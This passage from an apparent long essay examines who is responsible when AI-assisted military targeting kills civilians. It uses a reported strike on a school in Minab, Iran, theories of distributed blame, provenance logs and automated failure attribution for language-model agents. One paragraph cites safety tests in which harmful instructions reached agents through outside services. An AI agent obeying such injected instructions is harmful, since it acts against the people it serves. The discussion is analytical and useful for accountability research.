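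A UN fact-finding mission on Iran went much further in September. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The investigators called the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target more than negligence. They concluded that the United States had recklessly aimed at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The Department of Defense declined to comment on the report, according to the Los Angeles Times.

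The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without verifying it properly. The press accounts of old records do not explain this. If the mission is right, there was a second path of information, probably a more recent one, and the table is missing at least one row. Newser also cites people who said that the database listed the building as a factory, possibly through confusion with a nearby arms depot. A commander's presence, a factory and a naval facility could all appear in one target file, but they would have led reviewers to ask different questions. Someone checking for a factory might look for lorries and chimneys, while someone looking for a commander might care little what the building was for.

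Information about the mistake has spread slowly. Within a week of the strike, US analysts had finished the first two stages of a damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen reports that commanders never ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, study all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, because the investigators should have no connection to agencies that might have had a role in the strike. That concern is reasonable, since the DIA had supplied the label. But it does not explain why, according to Cohen's sources, only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

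### Who knew that the record was old

The biggest gap in the trace is what individual people knew. CNN's sources said that senior commanders received warnings, but the public accounts don't show whether a warning was attached to the Minab record or covered the whole list. Common Dreams describes warnings that the database of strike targets in Iran was badly out of date, which could mean either. An officer who saw only a general warning knew that some of several thousand records were probably wrong, while an officer who saw a warning on the Minab record had a reason to look at this building. The UN finding that the United States was aware of a substantial risk applies more easily to the second officer, though whether either is legally responsible is a separate question.

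It is also unclear what the 2019 analyst did after logging the remarks. The analyst may have told a supervisor, asked the DIA for a correction, or assumed that the tool would pass the remarks on. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures exist for reporting such concerns and for reviewing a target after someone raises a concern about it. If no procedure existed, the analyst may have done everything the job required. If one did, an investigator would want to know whether the analyst used it and who received the report.

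The public accounts also do not reveal who set the priorities that put the site on the first day's list, or how long anyone looked at the file before approving it. Maven's logs might show which users opened the Minab entry, for how long, and whether a recent image was on the screen, but not whether a reviewer noticed the playground.

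## From causal contribution to responsibility

A complete log of who opened the Minab file would help show what each person contributed to the strike, but not who should answer for it. Some philosophers argue that when enough people and machines take part in a decision, nobody may deserve the blame. Their critics reply that responsibility merely shifts to people investigators tend to overlook, such as those who approved the software.

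### Too many candidates, or none

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. He called this the *problem of many hands*. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses. She also observed that people excuse software faults as inevitable, blame the computer itself, and let companies own programs without accepting liability for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly notes that it is hard to link any one person directly to a harm because people and technology share tasks and affect each other.

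Marta Bo's 2025 paper on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, quotes an account of how people involved in an air strike can deflect blame for civilian deaths. The person who estimated civilian casualties may feel that the commander pushed for an unrealistic figure. The commander may believe that the strike was within the permitted limits and that the information was good. Both can blame the intelligence, and each excuse may be partly true.

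A *responsibility gap* arises when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm. This differs from Thompson's problem, in which so many officials contribute that it is hard to identify who is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, which seems to make it unfair to blame either of them. In 2007 Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons. He argued that neither the programmer, nor the commander, nor the machine could fairly be held responsible for some of the deaths such a weapon might cause. Since he thought a just war requires somebody to answer for each killing, he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

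This kind of gap can arise without a machine. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an example with two factories that each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant. Suppose either load would poison a river, and both factories decide at the same moment whether to dump. If a factory is responsible only when it could have guaranteed a clean river by itself, neither is ever responsible. Even when only one dumps, it could not have guaranteed a clean river, because the other might have dumped too.

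This result may be a reason to reject such a strict test. But Jiang and Naumov also study "higher-order" responsibility, which concerns who could have prevented the gap. Suppose the second factory decides after seeing what the first has done. The first still can't guarantee a clean river, but it can guarantee that any damage is plainly the second factory's doing if it holds back. Similarly, a commander may be unable to guarantee that no strike goes wrong, but able to require one named person to check each old record. A commander who doesn't do this is answerable for failing to assign that duty.

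### Accepting a risk, and approving a system

Matthias and Sparrow rely on unpredictability, but people often know how frequently a tool fails without knowing where it will fail next. If a test finds that 10 per cent of the names on a list are wrong, a commander who approves 1,000 such names should expect about 100 mistakes. The commander accepts the risk to those 100 people without choosing any of them. A designer who has the same test result and still supplies the tool accepts that risk too.

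This reply is weaker for faults that nobody had discovered. In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Holland Michel (2024) thinks it not entirely fair to push accountability on to the people who built and tested a system, since they can't be blamed for failing to fix a problem nobody knew about. That seems right if they tested thoroughly, but ignorance is a poor excuse if they tested a model only on images of deserts and then sold it for use in cities.

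The philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, separates responsibility from blame. He holds that some person or organisation is always responsible for what a military AI system does, although it's possible that nobody deserves blame. He imagines a ship whose defences must hit 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to give approval. The operator is formally in charge but has no time to judge anything. Simpson thinks it would be exploitative for the military to protect itself by holding that person liable.

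Simpson goes further and argues that a commander who uses an approved decision-support system as instructed is not to blame for following its advice. Responsibility falls mainly on the people and institutions that authorised the system and regulate its use. His title refers to a move that the program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would choose the move. It baffled expert commentators but proved decisive. Simpson argues that a commander who receives an equally strange battle plan can judge it only by the system's general record, because the plan contradicts everything that commanders have learned about good plans.

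Simpson's argument is plausible for strange plans but weaker for a list of targets. An analyst who doubts that a vehicle is a missile launcher can open the image, whereas Lee Sedol's commentators could not see how the game would turn out. If the analyst has time to look and doesn't, the fact that another office approved the software is a weak excuse. The argument fits a targeting cell best when the work moves too fast for anyone to look, and in that case the people who set the pace have the most to explain.

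Many of these duties can exist before anything goes wrong. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen points out that targeting may involve hundreds of people working for months, and that people set the limits within which a weapon then operates. He compares focusing only on the last stage to blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by how the hospital organised its work. An organisation can name the person who must set and review each limit. That person also needs the information the duty depends on, which the Royal Navy's duty holder may not always get.

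### How decisive was each approval?

None of these replies measures what one participant contributed to a particular outcome. The most common test in civil cases is whether the harm would have happened *but for* a person's act. This test fails when there were more causes than the harm required. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote changed the result, so the test implies that nobody caused the victory.

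Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by allowing changes to what other people did. They count the fewest other changes needed before one participant's act becomes decisive, call that number k, and define:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the winner. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, every voter on the winning side is decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five losing voters have a degree of 0 because they did not cause the result.

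Now suppose that three reviewers all approve a strike that kills civilians. Their degrees depend on how many approvals the rules required.

| Rule | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of each reviewer | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Two approvals are enough | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| One approval is enough | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

When all three approvals are necessary, any reviewer could have stopped the strike by refusing, but when two are enough, stopping it would have taken two refusals. The degrees of responsibility in the last column are not shares of a fixed sum. Each reviewer in the first row has a degree of 1, not a third, even though two colleagues also signed, and adding a fourth compulsory reviewer would leave everyone at 1.

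The degree of an act can depend on what somebody else did. If two approvals are enough and one reviewer refuses, the two who approved each have a degree of 1. If the third reviewer approves without reading the file, they each drop to 1/2. They were no more careful in the second case, so it would be odd to reduce their punishment. Chockler and Halpern note that American law often doesn't reduce it. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock and both rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, each has a degree of 1/2. But if Billy has no money, the owner may be able to recover the full $100 from Suzy.

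Someone who wants shares that add up to 1 could use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the difference each participant makes on joining, across every possible order of joining. The three reviewers would each get a third under all three rules, because their positions are identical. These shares no longer show whether one refusal would have saved anybody. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) mentions another drawback, that people who contribute more to a joint task may get more of the blame. In a targeting cell, that could penalise the analyst who did most of the checking.

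Some measures do worse than either when there are more causes than necessary to produce the outcome. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) measures how much one participant's movement limits another's safe options. If two cars accelerate from opposite sides towards a stationary car between them, each scores zero because the other would have hit it anyway. The paper acknowledges this problem and recommends measuring the group's responsibility in such cases.

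Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. It gives the only voter in a 1–0 election the same score as each winning voter in a 100–99 election. In another of their examples, a porch that can bear 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give both people a degree of 1/2, apparently by mistake. The porch would have held if either load had been absent, so by their definition both have a degree of 1. Either way, both people get the same degree despite the difference in their loads. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving acts different weights, which would produce degrees of 0.9 and 0.1 if either load alone could break the porch.

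The result also depends on what the investigator includes in the causal model. Halpern explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that a model of a forest fire with no variable for unattended campfires can't identify a campfire as the cause. Oxygen can be a cause or just a background condition, depending on the model. An inquiry that models a strike as three approvals will therefore identify only the approvers as causes, even if the error was in a database that all three consulted. Halpern thinks that disputes about causes are often disputes about the model. This is Bateson's question about where to draw the boundary, and in an inquiry the answer can affect somebody's career.

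The degree of responsibility applies to a single event, whereas Douer and Meyer's entropy measure averages over many decisions. Its simplest examples assume that everyone knows exactly what each act would have led to. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends degrees of responsibility to groups whose actions have uncertain results. Such groups are more like a cell that relies on several classifiers.

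### What a reviewer believed

Being decisive is different from deserving blame. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. When the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each marksman thought that all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a *degree of blame* of 1/10.

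A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should have expected, given what they believed before acting. Suppose all three approvals are necessary, and a reviewer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the building is a school. If it is a school, the reviewer will have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the children's deaths, so the degree of blame is 0.05 × 1, or 0.05. If a warning on the record raises the reviewer's estimate to 40 per cent, the degree of blame rises to 0.40, even though the approval is the same and just as decisive.

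Taken literally, this would reward people for not looking, since a reviewer who never reads warnings never has to raise the estimate. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow a second calculation that uses what the person should have known. They describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is 0 by the doctor's own beliefs, but high if any competent doctor would have known the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure. The formula can't determine what a competent doctor would have known, so a court or a profession has to set the standard.

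The measure also leaves out how bad the outcome would be. Most people would call it reckless to bomb a building with a 5 per cent chance of being a full school, even though the score would be only 0.05. Chockler and Halpern state that they do not cover intentions or the alternatives a person had, both of which matter for moral judgement.

The difference between degree of responsibility and degree of blame is useful for AI tools. A classifier's label can have a degree of responsibility of 1, because the strike would not have happened without it. Degree of blame requires beliefs about what might happen, so an investigator would have to show that a classifier has such beliefs before assigning it a degree of blame.

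### The nearest person, or everyone in the network

After an accident, the public rarely works out how much each party contributed to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people often blame the human nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. The term compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

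One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes couldn't help because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct display of the cooling water's level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

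A *Los Angeles Times* headline two weeks later blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made it worse, but Elish argues that they decided wrongly because the instruments gave them the wrong information, and that managers had ignored trouble with the clogged filters for weeks. In Hutchins's terms, the water level never reached the operators as a representational state they could use. A press account that starts with the operators' actions is likely to miss that.

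One objection is that the idea can excuse too much. An operator with little control may still have used it carelessly, and almost anyone in a large system can describe their own part as small. The idea works only if an investigator first establishes how much control the person had, and a map of the system helps with that. Elish's evidence also comes mostly from press coverage. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island did find systemic causes, though it too stressed human failures.

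Military cases don't always follow her pattern either. Holland Michel mentions drone strikes that hit civilians because the cameras were not sharp enough to show that they weren't soldiers, and says nobody was ultimately held accountable. Instead of blaming the operator, an organisation that wants to avoid blame can call the incident a technical failure, so that no one is held responsible.

In *Faultless responsibility*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016) takes nearly the opposite approach to Elish's newspapers. He examines harms that result from many actions, each morally neutral. One person logs a remark in the wrong tool, another designs a platform without a certain link, and a third reuses an old label. None of them intends any harm. Floridi observes that if Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and the two actions together cause a disaster, it doesn't follow that either meant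 to cause it. If we evaluate only intentional actions, we will therefore overlook the disaster.

He proposes to start from the condition of those affected and work backwards. He would hold everyone and everything in the network that helped to cause the harm fully responsible, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to make an exception. He borrows an idea from each of three fields. *Back propagation*, used to train neural networks, passes the error in the output back through the layers so that each connection can be adjusted. *Strict liability* in law holds people liable for some harms without proof of fault. *Common knowledge* means that everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it. If all participants know beforehand that they share responsibility for the result, they have a reason to watch each other's work.

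In Floridi's proposal, as with Chockler and Halpern's reviewers, one person's full responsibility does not reduce another's. Floridi also cares more about changing how groups behave than about punishing individuals, which makes his proposal less harsh than it sounds. Still, it seems unfair to hold an analyst fully responsible for a harm the analyst did everything possible to prevent. Floridi could allow an exception, but then most of the hard cases would depend on the exceptions. Shared responsibility can also make people less careful, if each assumes that others are watching. And Floridi's network includes programs, which can be corrected but can't explain themselves to a court or compensate a family. For a targeting cell, his proposal seems better suited to deciding who must help fix the process than to deciding whom to punish.

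### What the law asks

Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In a large cell, each planner may reasonably assume that somebody else has verified the target. The rule also doesn't clearly cover an analyst who failed to correct a database years earlier, when nobody was planning an attack. A failure to take precautions is not in itself a crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court.

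To convict an individual of attacking civilians, a court normally has to find intent. Bo explains that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent, so a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank is generally not guilty. In a distributed error, everybody may be in that soldier's position. The planners intended to hit a naval building, and the error had made a school look like one.

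*Command responsibility* can make military commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control. Under the court's statute, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Bo reports that many people regard the commander as the answer to the accountability gap. But this form of liability requires a crime by a subordinate. Software is not a subordinate, and if all the subordinates made honest mistakes, there was no crime for the commander to prevent.

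*State responsibility* fits a distributed error better. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, and generally has to make reparation if that conduct breaks international law. The victims don't need to identify which officer or database was at fault. But they may struggle to find a court that can hear the case, because states are usually immune in each other's courts and the International Court of Justice needs their consent. In Bovens's terms, the state is an actor that often faces no forum able to impose consequences.

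Bo's article replies to Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons. Heller argues that human soldiers already make mistakes for which nobody is criminally responsible, so a responsibility gap created by machines matters only if it is larger than the existing one. That is a reasonable point when a state is deciding whether to use a new weapon, but Bo replies that the existing gap isn't inevitable and that human and machine errors are now too closely linked to compare separately. She also refers to *forced errors*, mistakes that a person really does make but that earlier faults in the system made inevitable.

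Linked errors complicate each stage of a criminal case. If a system failed in a way its user did not expect, it may be unclear who carried out the attack. The act that caused the harm may have happened years earlier and far away, so a court would have to ask whether the person who acted could have foreseen the harm. If the model is opaque, it may be impossible to prove what caused its output. When Bo wrote, there had been no war-crimes prosecutions over AI-enabled targeting to show how courts would handle these problems.

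Bo expects the law to move from punishing people for what they did towards punishing them for failing to supervise, and from intent towards knowledge of a risk. This would cover a commander who ignored a warning about old records, which matters for Minab, where the UN mission described the attack as reckless. It would also create a new danger, because the easiest person to accuse of poor supervision is the last one who could have pressed "stop", and Bo worries that courts may misplace responsibility on operators. In her survey of accidents with aircraft and self-driving vehicles, responsibility often stayed with the pilot or driver even as control moved to the automation. A supervision offence would need to take account of what the supervisor could see and how much time they had to act.

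### The accountability surface

Holland Michel looks at the whole organisation instead of the accused. He calls the degree to which people in a military can be held accountable for undue harm its *accountability surface*, by analogy with a computer system's *attack surface*, the extent to which it is open to hacking. Any new tool may make the accountability surface larger or smaller. He applies the idea to every technology that supports or replaces a human decision, so it covers a cell's software even if that software never fires a weapon.

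The surface depends on what happens in practice. A military may have detailed rules and still hold the wrong person accountable, or give a soldier only a verbal reprimand for a decision that killed several civilians. More human involvement doesn't necessarily help, because each additional person who handles a decision can make it harder to establish who was responsible.

Two cells could use the same ranking tool, with the same error rate, but control its threshold differently. In one, a named officer sets the threshold, and changing it requires a signature. In the other, a contractor adjusts it remotely whenever the list becomes too short. If the tool ranks a farm lorry first and the lorry's driver dies, the first cell has somebody to question about the threshold. The second has a commander who approved what was on the screen, an analyst who trusted the list, and a contractor who had no duty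 towards the driver.

Holland Michel also stresses that safety and accountability can move in opposite directions. A tool might halve the number of mistaken strikes but leave nobody accountable for the rest. He recommends listing the ways the tool and its users could fail and asking of each failure, "With whom would the buck stop?" He wants governments to say publicly what they plan to do when such harm occurs.

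The surface has no unit of measurement, so two analysts could disagree about whether a tool had enlarged it. Holland Michel's argument that AI tends to shrink it also depends on errors that users can't detect. He says it would be unreasonable to hold people responsible for harm caused by such an error. That is fair to the user, but whoever chose to deploy a tool with such errors can still be asked why. He also concedes that existing military accountability is deeply imperfect, so a tool could shrink the surface without anyone noticing much difference.

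### A fair test for each person

A fair assignment of responsibility has to combine several of these ideas. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* cites a framework with nine factors, including causality, role, knowledge, foreseeability, capability and intent. Once an inquiry into a decision cell has established that a person contributed to the harm, four conditions cover most of what else it needs. *Knowledge* is what the person knew or should have known. *Control* is what they decided or could change in the process. *Role* is the duty that went with their position. *Capacity to prevent* is whether they could have stopped the harm, given the time, information and power available.

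Suppose the invented cell strikes a farm lorry that the classifier labelled as a missile launcher. An intelligence officer had lowered the classifier's threshold in March, the analyst forwarded the file without opening the image, and the commander approved it.

| Person | Knowledge | Control | Role | Capacity to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer | Knew that a lower threshold lets in more errors, but not which vehicles | Decided which labels could reach the list | Had to test the change and tell the analysts | Could have kept the old threshold |
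| Analyst | Didn't know it was a lorry, but the image would have shown it | Chose which files to forward | Had to check each label against the image | Had 90 seconds per vehicle |
| Commander | Saw a file with no sign of doubt | Could approve, refuse or delay | Had to make sure that someone had verified the target | Could have asked whether anyone had opened the image |

The analyst, who at first looks most at fault, deserves much of the blame if a glance at the image would have revealed a lorry, because 90 seconds was then enough. If a proper check takes much longer, the inquiry should turn to whoever set the length of the list. The intelligence officer's responsibility depends on whether he or she tested the new threshold. The commander's depends partly on whether earlier files had arrived unchecked, because it's harder to claim surprise after the third one.

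The conditions help to separate blame from accountability, although they don't produce a score and people may weigh them differently. A commander who had the role but no warning, no time and no way of checking may still owe the lorry driver's family an explanation, but it would be unfair to punish the commander as if he or she had ignored a warning.

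## What records and design a decision cell needs

An inquiry can establish what the commander knew about the farm lorry only if somebody kept the evidence. A month after the strike, witnesses may confuse what they knew that morning with what they have heard since, and the supplier may have replaced the classifier. *Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct from records how an output or decision came about. A cell that wants traceability has to decide beforehand which records to keep.

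### What a later reviewer has to find

The table gives a minimum record for the lorry case, with invented entries.

| What to record | Entry in the lorry case | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age of the data | Drone image, taken at 09:12 | Whether the evidence was out of date |
| Model version and settings | Classifier 4.2, minimum score 0.60 | Whether another version or setting would have given a different result |
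| Output and its uncertainty | "Missile launcher", 0.64 | How doubtful the label was at the start |
| What the user saw, and for how long | Summary page without the score, 11 seconds | Whether the analyst could have noticed the mistake |
| Changes | Intelligence officer lowered the minimum score from 0.80 on 3 March | Who altered the process, and when |
| Dissent | Legal adviser asked for a second image; no reply | Whether anyone objected, and what happened next |
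| Approval and reason | Commander, 09:31, "launcher near supply route" | Who authorised the strike, and on what stated ground |

The fourth row is easy to leave out, because a program can log its own output more simply than what a person had on the screen. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a similar omission. They collected 220 failed runs of three systems built from language models, and kept everything each component received and produced. A language model searching the full records for the decisive mistake found the right step 30 per cent of the time, but only 17 per cent without the inputs and the description of the system. A targeting log that contains the label and the approval, but not the page the analyst was reading, also leaves out an input.

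### One decision written in PROV

PROV is a standard vocabulary for such records. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published it in 2013. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed features, such as an image, a label or a setting. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is in some way responsible for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

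An entity's features are fixed, so changing a setting creates a new entity and the old value stays in the record. The statements below describe the lorry decision in simplified notation, without the ranking tool or the legal adviser.

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `wasDerivedFrom(minimum-0.60, minimum-0.80)` | The new minimum score replaced an older one |
| `wasAttributedTo(minimum-0.60, intelligence-officer)` | The intelligence officer set it |
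| `used(labelling, image-0912)` | The labelling used the image from 09:12 |
| `used(labelling, minimum-0.60)` | It also used the new minimum score |
| `wasAssociatedWith(labelling, classifier-4.2)` | Version 4.2 of the classifier did the labelling |
| `wasGeneratedBy(launcher-label, labelling)` | The labelling produced the label "missile launcher" |
| `used(review, launcher-label)` | The review used that label |
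| `wasAssociatedWith(review, analyst)` | The analyst did the review |
| `wasGeneratedBy(target-file, review)` | The review produced the target file |
| `used(approval, target-file)` | The approval used the file |
| `wasAssociatedWith(approval, commander)` | The commander gave the approval |
| `wasGeneratedBy(strike-order, approval)` | The approval produced the strike order |

A reviewer can follow these statements backwards from the strike order to the image and the minimum score. The label scored 0.64, so the lorry would not have reached the list before March, when the minimum was still 0.80. PROV can also record when each activity started and ended, so the record can include the 11 seconds. It has no built-in term for a score or an objection, but users can add their own.

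No statement connects the review to the image, which suggests that the analyst never opened it. This is weak evidence, because PROV allows incomplete descriptions and the analyst might have seen the image on a colleague's screen. The missing statement becomes good evidence if the software records every time the image is opened and the analyst had no other way to see it.

PROV uses the same relation to link the classifier to the labelling and the commander to the approval, so a reviewer still needs the order that authorised the commander to approve the strike.

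### How a complete log can mislead

The reason a commander logs may not be the actual reason for the approval. Suppose the approval form offers a list of reasons, with "matches known pattern" at the top. If nine in ten approvals give that reason, the pattern probably reflects the form's design more than the commanders' reasoning. A commander may also approve because a superior wants results by noon, and only afterward look for a reason to enter.

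Language models raise a similar problem. The reasoning a model prints before its answer is itself an output, and the model might have given the same answer without it. An engineer can test this by changing a step in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, but nobody can run this test on the commander.

People also settle a good deal by talking. The legal adviser may have asked "Are we sure about this one?" and accepted a shrug. An audio recording would capture the question but might miss the shrug. Staff who know that every doubt they voice may reach a court might also keep their doubts to themselves, or share them only where they aren't being recorded.

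Information that nobody sent leaves no log entry. The 2019 remarks about the Minab school were in a tool with no link to the main database, so even a perfect log of that database would not have contained them. Software can record some omissions, but only if the cell decides beforehand what should arrive. For example, it could record "not received" when a civilian-harm review due before an approval misses its deadline.

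### Traceability is not accountability

Even a complete and honest record would not make anyone answer for the lorry driver's death. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler describes traceability as a technical attribute and accountability as a moral and legal condition, in which a human must answer for what they did or failed to do.

Filler thinks people worry too much about opaque machines. Human decisions under stress have always been opaque, because fear, memory and time pressure influence them. An AI system can leave a more detailed record, including the options it rejected. The commander is still responsible, and the record gives others the evidence they need to hold the commander to account. If nobody does, Filler blames the institution's choices or negligence rather than the technology.

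Someone can also be held accountable when there is hardly any trace of their personal contribution. In Filler's example, the captain of a US Navy ship is asleep in her cabin when a negligent collision occurs. She loses her command anyway, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. Conversely, even a perfect PROV record doesn't create accountability if no court, inspector or superior ever reads it.

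Filler's argument works less well for what a tool leaves out. The ranking tool's log may list all 260 vehicles it hid, but the commander never considered them, so the log is not evidence of the commander's judgement. A long record can also discourage judgement. Filler warns of a "moral car wash", in which layers of computation, scores and validation let leaders feel that a strike was technically authorised rather than their own decision.

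Pfaff also holds that nobody may ethically or legally use a system that they can't reliably understand in the setting at hand. This is a demanding rule for a commander who didn't choose the software and can't test it. He warns that if commanders must answer for whatever they should have known, they may avoid useful systems that they can't fully understand. But if they answer only for what they can know, an opaque machine may become an excuse for human failure. A workable compromise might be to expect commanders to know a tool's tested error rate and limits, and to make the organisation responsible for supplying that information.

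### Finding the faulty step automatically

Long logs are slow to read, so software engineers have tried to automate the search. They have tested this mainly on teams of *language-model agents*, programs in which a language model acts in steps, uses tools and passes messages to other agents. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that such an agent can fail silently and end with a wrong or unsafe result.

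The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, contains 184 failed runs. Its makers marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each, then asked language models to find them. The models read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or narrowed it down by repeated halving. The best accuracy was about 54 per cent for the agent and 14 per cent for the step.

Its successor, *Who&When Pro*, has 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted an error into successful runs and kept only the cases that then failed, so they knew where each failure began, according to *ReCast* (2026). In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on the text-only runs. It compares the steps within a run by their words and word fragments and picks the most suspicious one. The table compares its results with those of earlier methods, including the step-by-step reading that *DeFA* (2026)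 repeated with three language models.

| Method and test cases | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original results on Who&When | 184 | 54% | 14% |
| Step-by-step reading on Who&When, in *DeFA* | 184 | 41–47% | 22–27% |
| Language model with the full records of Chen and colleagues | 220 | 66% | 30% |
| *RecordRoute* on records from the same collection | 218 | Not reported | 27% |
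| *RecordRoute* on inserted errors | 6,257 | Not given here | 91% |

The last two rows differ in several ways that may have contributed to the jump to 91 per cent. The runs with inserted errors have about six candidate steps each, and the others about 27, so even a random guess would do better on the runs with inserted errors. The program also had far more examples to learn from. And an inserted error may leave traces in the wording that a natural mistake doesn't. These figures don't show how much each difference matters, but mistakes in a targeting cell are natural ones, so 27 per cent is the more relevant figure.

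Software with this accuracy can still save a reviewer time. In the step-by-step tests in *DeFA*, the model chose a step within three of the correct one about 60 per cent of the time. A reviewer could start there and then read the steps before and after it. The software is usually better at identifying the agent than the step, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found for every method it compared. But the agent's name may be less useful than the step if the problem was in how the agents were connected.

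Which answer is "right" also depends on the definition used. Under the Who&When rule, the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction alone would have changed the outcome. In the lorry case, that is the classifier's label. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to a later checker if that checker was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, which here means the analyst. Neither rule assigns the failure to the intelligence officer, who changed the setting in March, long before the run began. A programmer who chooses between the rules is partly deciding what people's duties are, and may not notice. Even the experts who labelled these runs did not always agree at first. Their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

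### Why the reviewer may need to run it again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to finding causes by reading finished logs, because a reader can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. They quote an earlier study in which failures to verify "appear frequently even in successful runs". A reviewer who reads only the logs of bad strikes would not know whether failures to verify are also common in successful ones.

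Their example comes from a set of safety tests in which about 85 per cent of the unsafe results involved harmful instructions that reached the agent through an outside service. About 85 per cent of the classified test cases used that route, so the share of unsafe results alone does not show a weakness in handling such services. After adjustments for other differences between the cases, the data showed no clear effect of the route. Likewise, if most of a cell's candidates come from drone images, most of its mistaken strikes will too.

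Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to restore the system to a point partway through the run, change only the piece of history they suspect, and let it continue. In the lorry case, an engineer could replace the label with "unknown vehicle" and see whether the ranking tool still put the lorry on the list. Such experiments can reveal causes that a reader would be unlikely to guess. In one experiment they cite, language models corrected the same false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared as their own earlier thought.

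A snapshot can omit information needed to reproduce a system's behaviour. The two researchers saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored several copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed at random 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. With that position restored, all 24 matched. The final result was the same in every condition, so a test that checked only results would have missed these differences. The experiment didn't include a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change a model's behaviour.

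A cell should therefore keep a working copy of every model it retires, with its settings and any stored random state, and check that a restored run matches a known original. When exact repetition is impossible, as it may be with a model on a supplier's servers, engineers can repeat the run many times and compare how often each result occurs. Neither method works for people, because nobody can return the analyst to 09:30 that morning with the image open. Asking after a death what the analyst would have done is a poor substitute.

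### Measuring whether the cell fits its task

It is better to learn that a decision cell works badly before a run fails. Pfaff proposes assessing the people and tools together by how well they *fit* their situation. He borrows Searle's idea that beliefs should match the world, while intentions aim to make the world match them. For example, a target file should match what is on the ground, and a strike order is meant to change it.

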